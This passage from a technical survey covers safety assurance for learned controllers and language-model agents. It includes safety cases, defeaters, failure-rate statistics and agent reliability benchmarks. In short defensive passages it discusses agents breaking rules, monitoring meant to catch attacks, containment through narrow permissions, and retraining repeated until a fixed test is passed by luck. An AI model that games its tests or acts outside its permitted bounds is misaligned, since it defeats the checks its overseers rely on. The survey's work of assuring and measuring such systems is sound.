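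| 5. Verification | Results on data kept from the developers, and formal proofs where feasible | The model meets its requirements on inputs it has not met before |
| 6. Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions, and integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements in the real system |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must recognise stop signs. They first set an acceptable rate of missed signs, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They then derive three requirements from the braking distance and the number of video frames in which each sign appears. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

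If engineers average the 95% over all signs, a detector could pass even if it missed one sign in twenty in every frame where that sign appears. The car would then drive past the sign without detecting it, even though the requirement is based on the car having many chances to detect each sign.

The second stage turns the three requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The model must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. The ranges give 1,728 combinations, and the third stage requires data on every combination that can occur. The example uses German images, so the team removes signs not used on British roads. The team also adds synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain.

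Several trained models then meet the requirements, and the developers pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. For verification, other engineers test the model on deliberately difficult images, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Formal methods can prove that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer, but they do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. The car's computer requires a compressed version of the network, so in the last stage the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

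### A small argument for the cooling controller

The same steps work for the data hall, again with invented numbers. The owner tolerates damage once in a thousand years, and the trip at 24.5 °C fails on one demand in a thousand. The controller may therefore let the temperature reach 24.5 °C no more than once a year.

Suppose a neural network predicts the highest air temperature each possible command would cause over the next five minutes, and the controller uses the cheapest command with a predicted peak of 24 °C or less. The air can reach the trip only if a prediction is at least 0.5 °C too low. The controller makes 105,120 decisions a year, and in about one in a hundred of them, or 1,050, the predicted peak is close enough to 24 °C for such an error to matter. The network may therefore make the error in roughly one in a thousand of these critical decisions.

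| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The controller calls on the trip no more than once a year |
| Context | Outdoor temperature from −5 to 38 °C, heat load below a fixed cap, two or three pumps running |
| Assumption | The hazard analysis has identified the right requirement |
| Strategy | Argue that the network predicts well enough, then that the installed system matches the tested one |
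| Sub-goal | In critical decisions, no more than one prediction in 1,000 is at least 0.5 °C too low |
| Data requirement | Measured records for every combination of four outdoor-temperature bands, four load bands and two pump settings |
| Solution (test result) | In 3,000 critical cases kept from the developers, no prediction was 0.5 °C too low |

The test result supports the sub-goal with about 95% confidence, provided the 3,000 cases resemble those the controller will handle in service. This condition is the weakest point in the argument, for two reasons.

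One problem is a shortage of data. The hall has seldom run at full load on a very hot day, so the team will be tempted to use simulated data for those conditions. Good results on that data show only that the network matches the simulator.

The other reason is that the controller chooses its own cases. Warmer air is cheaper, so a command can seem both cheap and safe when the network underestimates its warming effect. If the network makes this dangerous error for one command in 1,000 and the controller compares 10,000 commands, about ten may seem safer than they are, and the controller tends to choose them because it looks for the cheapest option. The error rate can then be far higher among chosen commands than in the test set. A sound test would use the commands that the controller selects, and engineers would have to repeat it after every retraining.

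The road-sign example doesn't have this problem, because the detector doesn't affect which signs the car passes. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning for perception and prediction, and Paterson and colleagues list extending it to reinforcement learning as future work.

### Experience in industry

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), written by engineers at Siemens, describes an attempt at a full safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The work was part of safe.trAIn, a €23 million project with 16 partners. The team listed 22 known problems with AI and tried to show that it had dealt with each one that applied. Existing methods were enough for most of these.

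The team could not show this for four problems: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in rare situations, uncertainty in the model's answers, and operating data that drift away from the training data. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had adequately demonstrated a solution to the first. The team did not work on uncertainty and had not yet applied the available methods for drift. These gaps reflect unfinished work and do not prove that the problems are insoluble, but the first two are also weak points of the cooling argument. The team also had to set many of the pass marks by expert judgement, because it was often unclear how much each problem affected the safety of the whole train.

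*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023) presents an earlier case study of a small rover that brakes for obstacles. Its hazard analysis could feed an assurance case but is not a finished case. Zeller extended fault trees, which trace a hazard back to combinations of causes, to cover what he calls deficiencies. A deficiency is a limitation combined with the condition that exposes it, such as a camera network that recognises pedestrians poorly in the dark and a drive at night. An ordinary fault tree would miss this because nothing has broken. The extended trees showed where protection was missing. However, Zeller had no method for giving a deficiency a probability, so the trees can't yield an overall figure like the one the 61508 Association calculated for its pipeline protection.

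In medicine, other researchers applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge, because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a similar difficulty with an underwater vehicle. The researchers wanted to base the safety target on the performance of human divers, but a lack of data made this difficult. Both teams had trouble defining "safe enough", which they needed to do before assessing whether a network achieved it.

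Safety cases are less established in factory machinery. Wolny and colleagues report that machinery makers seldom write them and that no detailed example exists for AI in machinery. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues write in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (2026) that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 requires an assurance argument, but Wolny and colleagues write that it does not consider safety cases.

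Wolny and colleagues also report other researchers' criticism of AMLAS. The tree should let a reviewer judge each branch separately, but "sufficient" data and a "sufficiently" correct model depend on each other. In the data hall, a network that extrapolates well needs fewer records of hot days, so a reviewer can't judge whether there are enough records without knowing how well the network extrapolates.

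They propose an open reference example that anyone can criticise, and a gradual introduction of machines. A manufacturer would start with a few machines under close human supervision, then add more and reduce supervision as field data confirmed the assumptions in the argument. ENEOS took a similar path at Yokkaichi when it moved from six months of reviewed suggestions to 35 days of direct control.

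### Paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. One of them, XV230, was lost in September 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists further faults, including obscure language, outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", and his review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

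The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Its findings therefore count more against complacent authors than against the method, although the method did not stop those authors from producing a document that looked complete. Safety case authors can easily become just as complacent about a learned controller that has worked well for several years.

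Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the most prominent general criticism of safety cases, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies, in which people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Chris Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), writing that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

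Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this statement bold. The comparison is weak evidence by itself because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any form of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some other criticisms, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. Their concession carries some weight because Habli and Hawkins helped develop AMLAS.

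### Recording doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose countering the bias by making the search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument, a required part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and each could arise in the data hall. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a record of one hot afternoon when a critical prediction was 0.8 °C too low. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance if the test temperatures came from a corroded sensor. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. For example, the controller tends to choose commands that look better than they are, so the test result doesn't support the sub-goal even if every measurement was correct.

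Engineers can show that a defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the argument to remove it. In the data hall, they could repeat the test with commands the controller chose, or lower the controller's limit from 24 °C to 23.5 °C. If some doubt remains, they must examine it and decide openly whether to accept it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of reasoning to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. If an author goes through a list of causes of overheating to argue that the controller handles every cause, the argument also needs a claim that the list is complete. If that claim is unsupported, the argument has a visible gap. A hazard analysis such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions and their causes, could help support the claim.

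A team can still record only the doubts that occur to it, and complacent authors could fill a page with easy ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that such reviewers usually look at a case only periodically and mostly near the end. A critic of safety cases, writing to the System Safety mailing list in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argues that reviewers have the same bias as authors.

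Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of a countercase, an assurance case arguing that the system is unsafe, may help here. If an independent reviewer has to write one, the reviewer's confirmation bias favours finding faults. It is uncertain whether this prevents accidents. Wolny and colleagues concede that the empirical evidence for safety cases in general is weak, and add that the same is true of many software engineering methods, because good experiments are expensive.

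### How much confidence the evidence gives

An owner who has read the argument still has to decide whether it is strong enough. Multiplying the probabilities of its claims doesn't work well. If the argument needs 20 claims and the owner is 99% sure of each, the product is only 82%. That figure assumes the doubts are unrelated, but one faulty simulator could undermine ten of the claims at once.

Another approach is to count defeaters, which are reasons the assurance argument might be wrong. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that engineers have resolved nine of ten known defeaters. Confidence should rise as they resolve more, but the notation doesn't define by how much, and the unresolved defeater may matter more than the other nine.

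Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how well a piece of evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false. Let the claim be that the network predicts well on hot days at full load. Suppose it passes a test on the simulator that produced its training data. A good network would pass with probability 0.95, but a bad one might pass with probability 0.85, because both learned from that simulator. The measure is then 0.10/1.80, or about 0.06, so the test is nearly worthless. With real measurements from hot days, a bad network might pass with probability 0.10, and the measure rises to 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81.

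These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" over numbers. The comparison is still useful because it exposes a test that the network would have passed anyway. But it doesn't tell the owner when to stop, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves the thresholds to the people applying it. Failure rates measured in tests and in service can supply part of the answer, but only for claims about events that can be counted.

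### Keeping the case valid during operation

An assurance case that was sound at launch can become wrong when the plant or the model changes. Paterson and colleagues therefore include two kinds of monitoring in the last stage of AMLAS. Online monitoring checks whether the component still meets its requirements, and the system switches to another component or mode if it does not. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. For example, using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue, so the team revisited its hazard analysis.

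Locherer and colleagues attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to individual claims in the argument. For a system that detects people, an indicator might count consecutive frames in which the system misses a person. Five in a row would show that a claim no longer holds, and engineers would then look for the cause and update the system.

This suits the cooling controller well because, five minutes after each decision, software can compare the predicted peak with the measured one. The comparison needs a sensor that the controller does not use. A camera that misses a person often gets no such correction. The cooling controller makes about 88 critical decisions a month. At the permitted error rate, a month with two or more dangerous errors should occur about once in 23 years, so a second dangerous error within a month is good reason to return control to the conventional rules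 and investigate.

A controller that learns every night needs a safety argument that covers the updating procedure. The team could claim that no new version takes control until it has passed the 3,000-case test, but they would have to keep adding fresh cases and limit the number of attempts. If the procedure could keep producing versions until one passed the same cases, the test would no longer be independent of the training, and a bad version would eventually pass by luck.

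### Language-model agents

AMLAS begins with a description of what the component does and where it operates. An agent that repairs cloud services has no compact description of this kind, because it may read any log message and run any command its permissions allow. Paterson and colleagues state that their work mainly concerns traditional machine learning rather than large language models.

Recent work has extended the argument structure to general-purpose models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) calls for the same systematic treatment of narrow and general AI systems, with particular attention to new hazardous behaviours and to the open settings in which companies deploy advanced models. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for systems that change quickly and applies them to a government system that evaluates tenders. This application is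 closer to company purchasing than to plant control.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a powerful model will not enable cyber attacks. The argument relies partly on safeguards around the model, including a claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. This claim has a defeater, or reason to doubt it, and the researchers who made the original argument do not say whether they would remove the doubt or accept it. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove it, the case fails.

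Containment can supply the boundary missing from the safety argument for an industrial agent. Suppose the cloud agent may restart only 40 named servers that store no data, one at a time, and may undo only software changes made in the past hour. Engineers can then argue that no permitted sequence of actions will destroy data or stop more than one server at once. Tests of the permission system provide the evidence, and the claim holds however badly the model reasons.

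A claim that the agent usually picks the right repair is much harder to support. The company that builds the agent often buys the language model from a vendor and can't inspect its training data or development log, so it has little evidence for the third and fourth stages of AMLAS. It can still test the finished agent on past incidents and in its own cloud. Pan and colleagues would require new tests after any change of model, so the company also needs the vendor to agree not to change the model without notice.

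## Statistics: estimating how often the system fails

The owner of the data hall has limited how often the servers may overheat, so someone has to estimate how often the learned controller makes a dangerous decision. Reliability statisticians run the system, count its failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could be. They don't need to know how a neural network reaches its answers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that the growing use of machine learning makes evidence from operation more important.

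### Counting failures and exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which a failure could have happened. In their September 2026 programme for AI reliability, Pan and colleagues measure exposure in miles for a vehicle and in task-hours or tool calls for an agent. They would use incident reports to classify the causes of failure but not to estimate rates, because the number of runs without an incident is unknown.

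For an agent, the definition of failure has to cover the reasoning as well as the result. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands over to a person, and as a failure when it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. This standard is strict, but an agent that used invalid reasoning to choose the right server to restart may choose the wrong one next time.

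Protective equipment makes unsafe decisions harder to count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done. Similarly, once the backup cooling starts in the data hall, nobody can observe whether the air would have reached 32 °C. Engineers can avoid this problem by calling a decision unsafe if it lets the air reach the 24.5 °C trip point, which a sensor can record directly.

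In Pan and colleagues' programme, tests before launch give a first estimate of the failure rate, and monitoring in service shows whether it still holds. Staff log each failure with the software version, conditions and exposure, correct the cause, and compare the failure rate before and after the repair. Narrowing an agent's permissions and retraining both count as repairs.

### What a clean record supports

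A demand is one occasion on which the system must act, such as one of the cooling controller's five-minute decisions. Suppose each demand fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

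p ≈ 3/n.

If a system handles n demands without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 3/n. The 3,000 test cases without a failure in the cooling controller's safety argument therefore supported an error rate of at most one in 1,000.

| Claim | Operation needed without a failure | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100 demands | About 300 demands | Depends on how often demands occur |
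| One unsafe cooling decision in 100,000 | About 300,000 decisions | Almost 3 years |
| One failure in ten million hours | About 30 million hours | About 3,400 years |

At 105,120 decisions a year, a rate of one unsafe decision in 100,000 means about one a year, which is roughly what the safety argument allows. To support that claim from field data alone, the owner needs almost three years of operation without an unsafe decision. If one occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the owner needs about four and a half years in total. The rate claimed in the last row is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for a function in continuous use.

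The 95% means that if a company tested a hundred controllers that were all exactly at the limit, about five would have clean records. It is easy to misread as the chance that a controller with a clean record is good enough.

### The conditions behind the count

A system's operational profile is the set of conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. The operating envelope, by contrast, defines only which conditions a claim covers. Suppose the cooling controller makes one unsafe decision in 1,000 when the outdoor temperature is above 35 °C, and none at other times. If 1% of its decisions are made in that heat, its overall rate is one unsafe decision in 100,000. At a hotter site where 20% are, the same controller makes one unsafe decision in 5,000.

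Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, therefore insist that test cases be statistically representative of operational use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Pan and colleagues also recommend accelerated tests, which concentrate on difficult conditions such as corrupted inputs or tool faults. These tests find weaknesses sooner, but the raw failure count no longer estimates the rate in service, and engineers must know the profile to correct it. For example, if half the tests use hot hours, but only 1% of service time is hot, and three in 10,000 of the hot tests fail, then hot hours contribute three in a million to the failure rate in service.

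The assumption of independence is also doubtful, and Salako and Muhammad call it approximate at best for successive decisions by one system. The cooling controller makes 288 decisions a day under much the same weather, pump conditions and computing load. Suppose the hall has ten very hot days a year, and a weakness affects either all of such a day or none of it. Three years without a failure then contain only 30 relevant demands, too few to rule out a bad day in every ten hot ones, or one a year. A bad day could contain 288 unsafe decisions, so the claim of one in 100,000 would be far too optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this clustering by adding a second unknown, the probability that an execution fails when the previous one also failed.

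Running the same controller in ten similar halls would produce 300,000 decisions in three and a half months. This helps if failures don't depend on the season, but a record that short might not include a single hot day.

### Retraining and the count

The bound applies to only one version of the controller, so a cautious analyst resets n to zero each time the controller is retrained. A controller retrained every night makes only 288 decisions per version. Even if none of them is unsafe, the upper bound on the failure rate is one unsafe decision in 96.

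Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about ordinary bug fixes. A fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much harm that fault could do. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining is more worrying because a programmer can review a few changed lines of code but not thousands of changed numbers in a network.

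The Yokkaichi controller's 35-day run lasted 840 hours, which supports only the claim that such failures happen less than once every 280 hours (about 12 days). Four years of routine production without a failure would support a rate below one failure in 16 months, but only if the same model had run throughout.

Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason not to restart the count completely when the learned component changes. If a conventional safety subsystem catches most of the component's failures, the whole system's failure rate may stay nearly constant. They call this a first approximation, because changing the component also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

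### Limits for very rare failures

Statisticians identified the limits of testing long before learned controllers came into use. Requirements for civil aircraft called for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, not counting software faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider such targets reasonable because, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they conclude that nobody could demonstrate that a system relying on complex software meets such a target. Combining tests with other evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet these targets.

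Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. One test unit would take an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to fail once. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers corrected it after each failure. After 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure; after 130, it was 70 times. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error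 only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which a program became steadily more reliable as developers removed its bugs. Even on the generous assumption that this trend continued, the developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target reliability, and the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

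Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight control computer may process ten inputs a second, so a simulator has little room to run faster than real time. The cooling controller acts only once every five minutes. If a simulator could test one decision in a tenth of a second, it would test 300,000 in a little over eight hours. It would also have to check whether each decision was safe, which Butler and Finelli warn may take much longer than producing the decision. A test with no failures would show how reliable the controller is in the simulated hall, but the owner would still need measurements from the real hall to show that the simulation was accurate.

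These limits matter less for a controller with a separate safety trip. If the cooling controller had no trip, it would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure to support the owner's target from operating data alone. With the trip, engineers only have to show that the learned controller triggers it no more than about once a year, which they can practically measure in service.

### Adding prior knowledge

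The 3/n bound doesn't account for what engineers knew before the test. They may have verified the limits on the controller's commands, or seen many similar systems work well. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how probable each possible failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the data. But a complete prior usually contains more detail than anyone can justify, and with few or no failures to correct it, the unjustified detail can determine the answer.

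Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this danger. The analyst makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher than one in a million". Infinitely many priors agree with it, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Let θ be the prior confidence that the system meets a demanding engineering goal ε, and let p be the less demanding limit that the analyst wants to claim. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is at least

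θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The formula assumes that the system is either a good one that only just meets the goal ε or a bad one that only just misses the limit p. Telling these two apart takes a longer failure-free record than any other pair of good and bad systems would, so the assumption is conservative. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to show that its self-driving cars cause no more fatal events per mile than human drivers, with an engineering goal of a rate 100 times lower. The cooling figures below use the same formula with a limit of one unsafe decision in 100,000 and an invented goal of one in a million. Both examples use a 95% confidence target.

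| Prior confidence in the goal | Car: miles without a fatality | Cooling controller: decisions without an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| None used (classical bound) | 275 million | 300,000 (almost 3 years) |
| 90% | 69 million | 83,000 (9 to 10 months) |
| 10% | 476 million | 571,000 (5.4 years) |

In the cooling example, strong prior knowledge reduces the testing needed by almost three quarters, but weak prior knowledge nearly doubles it. The break-even point is a prior confidence of about 56%. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim that the system performs better than the engineering goal, because the analyst has given no reason to believe that it does.

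The reduction in required miles depends on the evidence for the 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues would estimate this prior from the proportion of similarly verified systems that later proved sound, and they expect most of the confidence to come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. Engineers have little such history for learned controllers, so a 90% prior for the controller alone would be hard to defend. The method also still assumes that the failure probability is constant and that demands are independent. If the car has already caused deaths, the method can require many more miles than a classical test. After 43 fatalities, it requires 79 billion miles to support an upper limit on the fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion for the classical test.

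Zhao and colleagues also examine a system that has changed. The analyst states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version drove 69 million clean miles, the new version needs 19 million more when φ is 99% and about 170 million when φ is 80%.

Suppose the old version of the cooling controller has just completed its 83,000 clean decisions. The same formula then gives how much more clean operation the new version needs.

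| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean operation |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 12 weeks |
| 95% | About 10 months |
| 80% | About 2 years |

Even with 95% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs slightly more testing than the old one did, because this is weaker assurance than the old version's 90% confidence in a demanding goal. Someone who retrains every week would need to be nearly certain that the updating procedure doesn't make the system worse, and the old version's clean record cannot establish that.

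Salako and Muhammad show that coarse records can lead analysts to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the records cautiously. Their example is a log that counts a monitor's errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms. In the data hall, if the log records only "trip error", the analyst cannot tell whether the backup cooling failed to start or started needlessly.

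### Is the system improving?

Engineers expect a system's failure rate to fall as they correct it, a trend statisticians call reliability growth. Pan and colleagues looked for it in public records from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report every disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. The records cover December 2017 to November 2019 and contain 479 disengagements by four companies.

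The model assumes that the expected number of disengagements in a month is the distance driven multiplied by a rate that rises or falls by a constant percentage each month. A simple version treats disengagements as independent, so the monthly counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real disengagements tend to cluster, since one confusing set of roadworks, for example, might cause several in a week. The counts then vary more than the Poisson model predicts (overdispersion), and the estimated trend is less certain than that model suggests.

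Pan and colleagues measured the excess variation with a factor that equals 1 when the Poisson model fits, then multiplied each margin of error by the square root of that factor.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | Overdispersion | Distinguishable from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 | Yes |
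| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 | No |

Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly under the simple model. The estimated slope was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction raises the standard error to 0.016, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. Waymo may have been improving, but these records aren't enough to establish that. Pan and colleagues recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring and not report progress.

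Waymo also had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile, so ranking companies by raw counts would put it last.

Disengagement records count takeovers rather than crashes, and they miss dangerous behaviour that led to no takeover. Zhao and colleagues consider predictions from disengagement trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Records of operator takeovers in a plant have the same weakness. If the operators at Yokkaichi had stopped their controller whenever its moves puzzled them, those takeovers would have looked like failures, and a later fall might only have meant that the operators had got used to the controller. Engineers at the data hall would do better to track trips, which do not depend on an operator's confidence, and to allow for the fact that one heatwave can cause several.

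### Reliability of language-model agents

Pan and colleagues believe that the same models would work for agents, but they know of no field records that link agents' failures to exposure, software version, tools and permissions. Without such records, the evidence comes mainly from laboratory benchmarks. Most benchmarks measure the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run, which does not show whether it would complete the same task again.

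In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure more than this. They used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds.

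Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of 0.2. They asked each agent how confident it was in its result and used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules. They used these runs to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

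| Group | What the metrics measure | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Outcomes varied between runs for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and formats, but rewording still caused trouble for many |
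| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score | The match improved noticeably, while separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent complies with the rules, and how serious its violations are | Compliance improved markedly in recent models, and severe violations were rare |

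Overall reliability, which excludes the safety metrics, improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs.

Accuracy is not enough because it doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Outcome consistency measures this. If an agent succeeds in a fraction q of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2q − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency score of 1. Another agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task has the same accuracy, but its consistency score is 0.36. A cloud company could assign the tasks that the first agent is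 known to fail to a person, but the second agent might fail on any task.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, but only for an agent that never fails.

Five runs are enough to reveal large inconsistencies but not to establish a low failure rate. If an agent succeeds in all five, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Five runs also overstate the consistency of an erratic agent. One that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 for consistency on average, although its true score is zero.

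τ-bench also shows the importance of defining failure correctly. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Agents appeared better calibrated on these tasks than on the full set. When a benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident.

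Neither benchmark involves industrial equipment or cloud repair, and neither measures failures per hour of service. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one version of the software that gives the model its tools, and other versions could behave differently. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, which may make agents seem more consistent than they are in normal use. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The study did not cover deliberate attacks. The robustness scores divide an agent's accuracy under faults by its normal accuracy, so an agent that usually fails can still score well.

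A cloud company therefore has to collect its own evidence, for example by replaying past incidents in a test environment. If the agent handles 300 different incidents without issuing a harmful command, the company can claim a failure rate below one in a hundred, provided that future incidents resemble past ones and the vendor does not change the model. If the company instead gets its 300 runs by replaying 60 incidents five times each, and the agent's failures depend mostly on the incident, it can claim only a rate below about one in twenty.

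## System safety: accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson argues that in many accidents every part works as designed and the harm comes from the way the parts interact. A failure rate misses these accidents because it counts only events defined as failures. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told process engineers, according to the trade magazine Control. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem", a phrase quoted in *System safety* (2018). On this view, engineers should work out which limits the whole system must stay within and design controls that enforce them, instead of aiming for more reliable components.

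*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air because it had wrongly registered a landing. The software did what its designers had specified, and this matched none of the failures they had defined.

### Failure modes and fault trees

Leveson's view challenges two older methods. One of them, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from a list of parts. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes how engineers write down the ways each part can fail, with the causes and effects. They then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which shows what to fix first. Part of an FMEA table for the data hall, with invented scores from 1 to 10, might look like this.

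| Part and failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump seizes | Less cold water until a spare pump starts | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Temperature sensor reads 3 °C too low | Controller cuts the cooling and the trip acts late | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Learned controller crashes | Conventional rules take over | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

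The sensor comes first, even though pumps fail more often, because its failure does more damage and is harder to notice.

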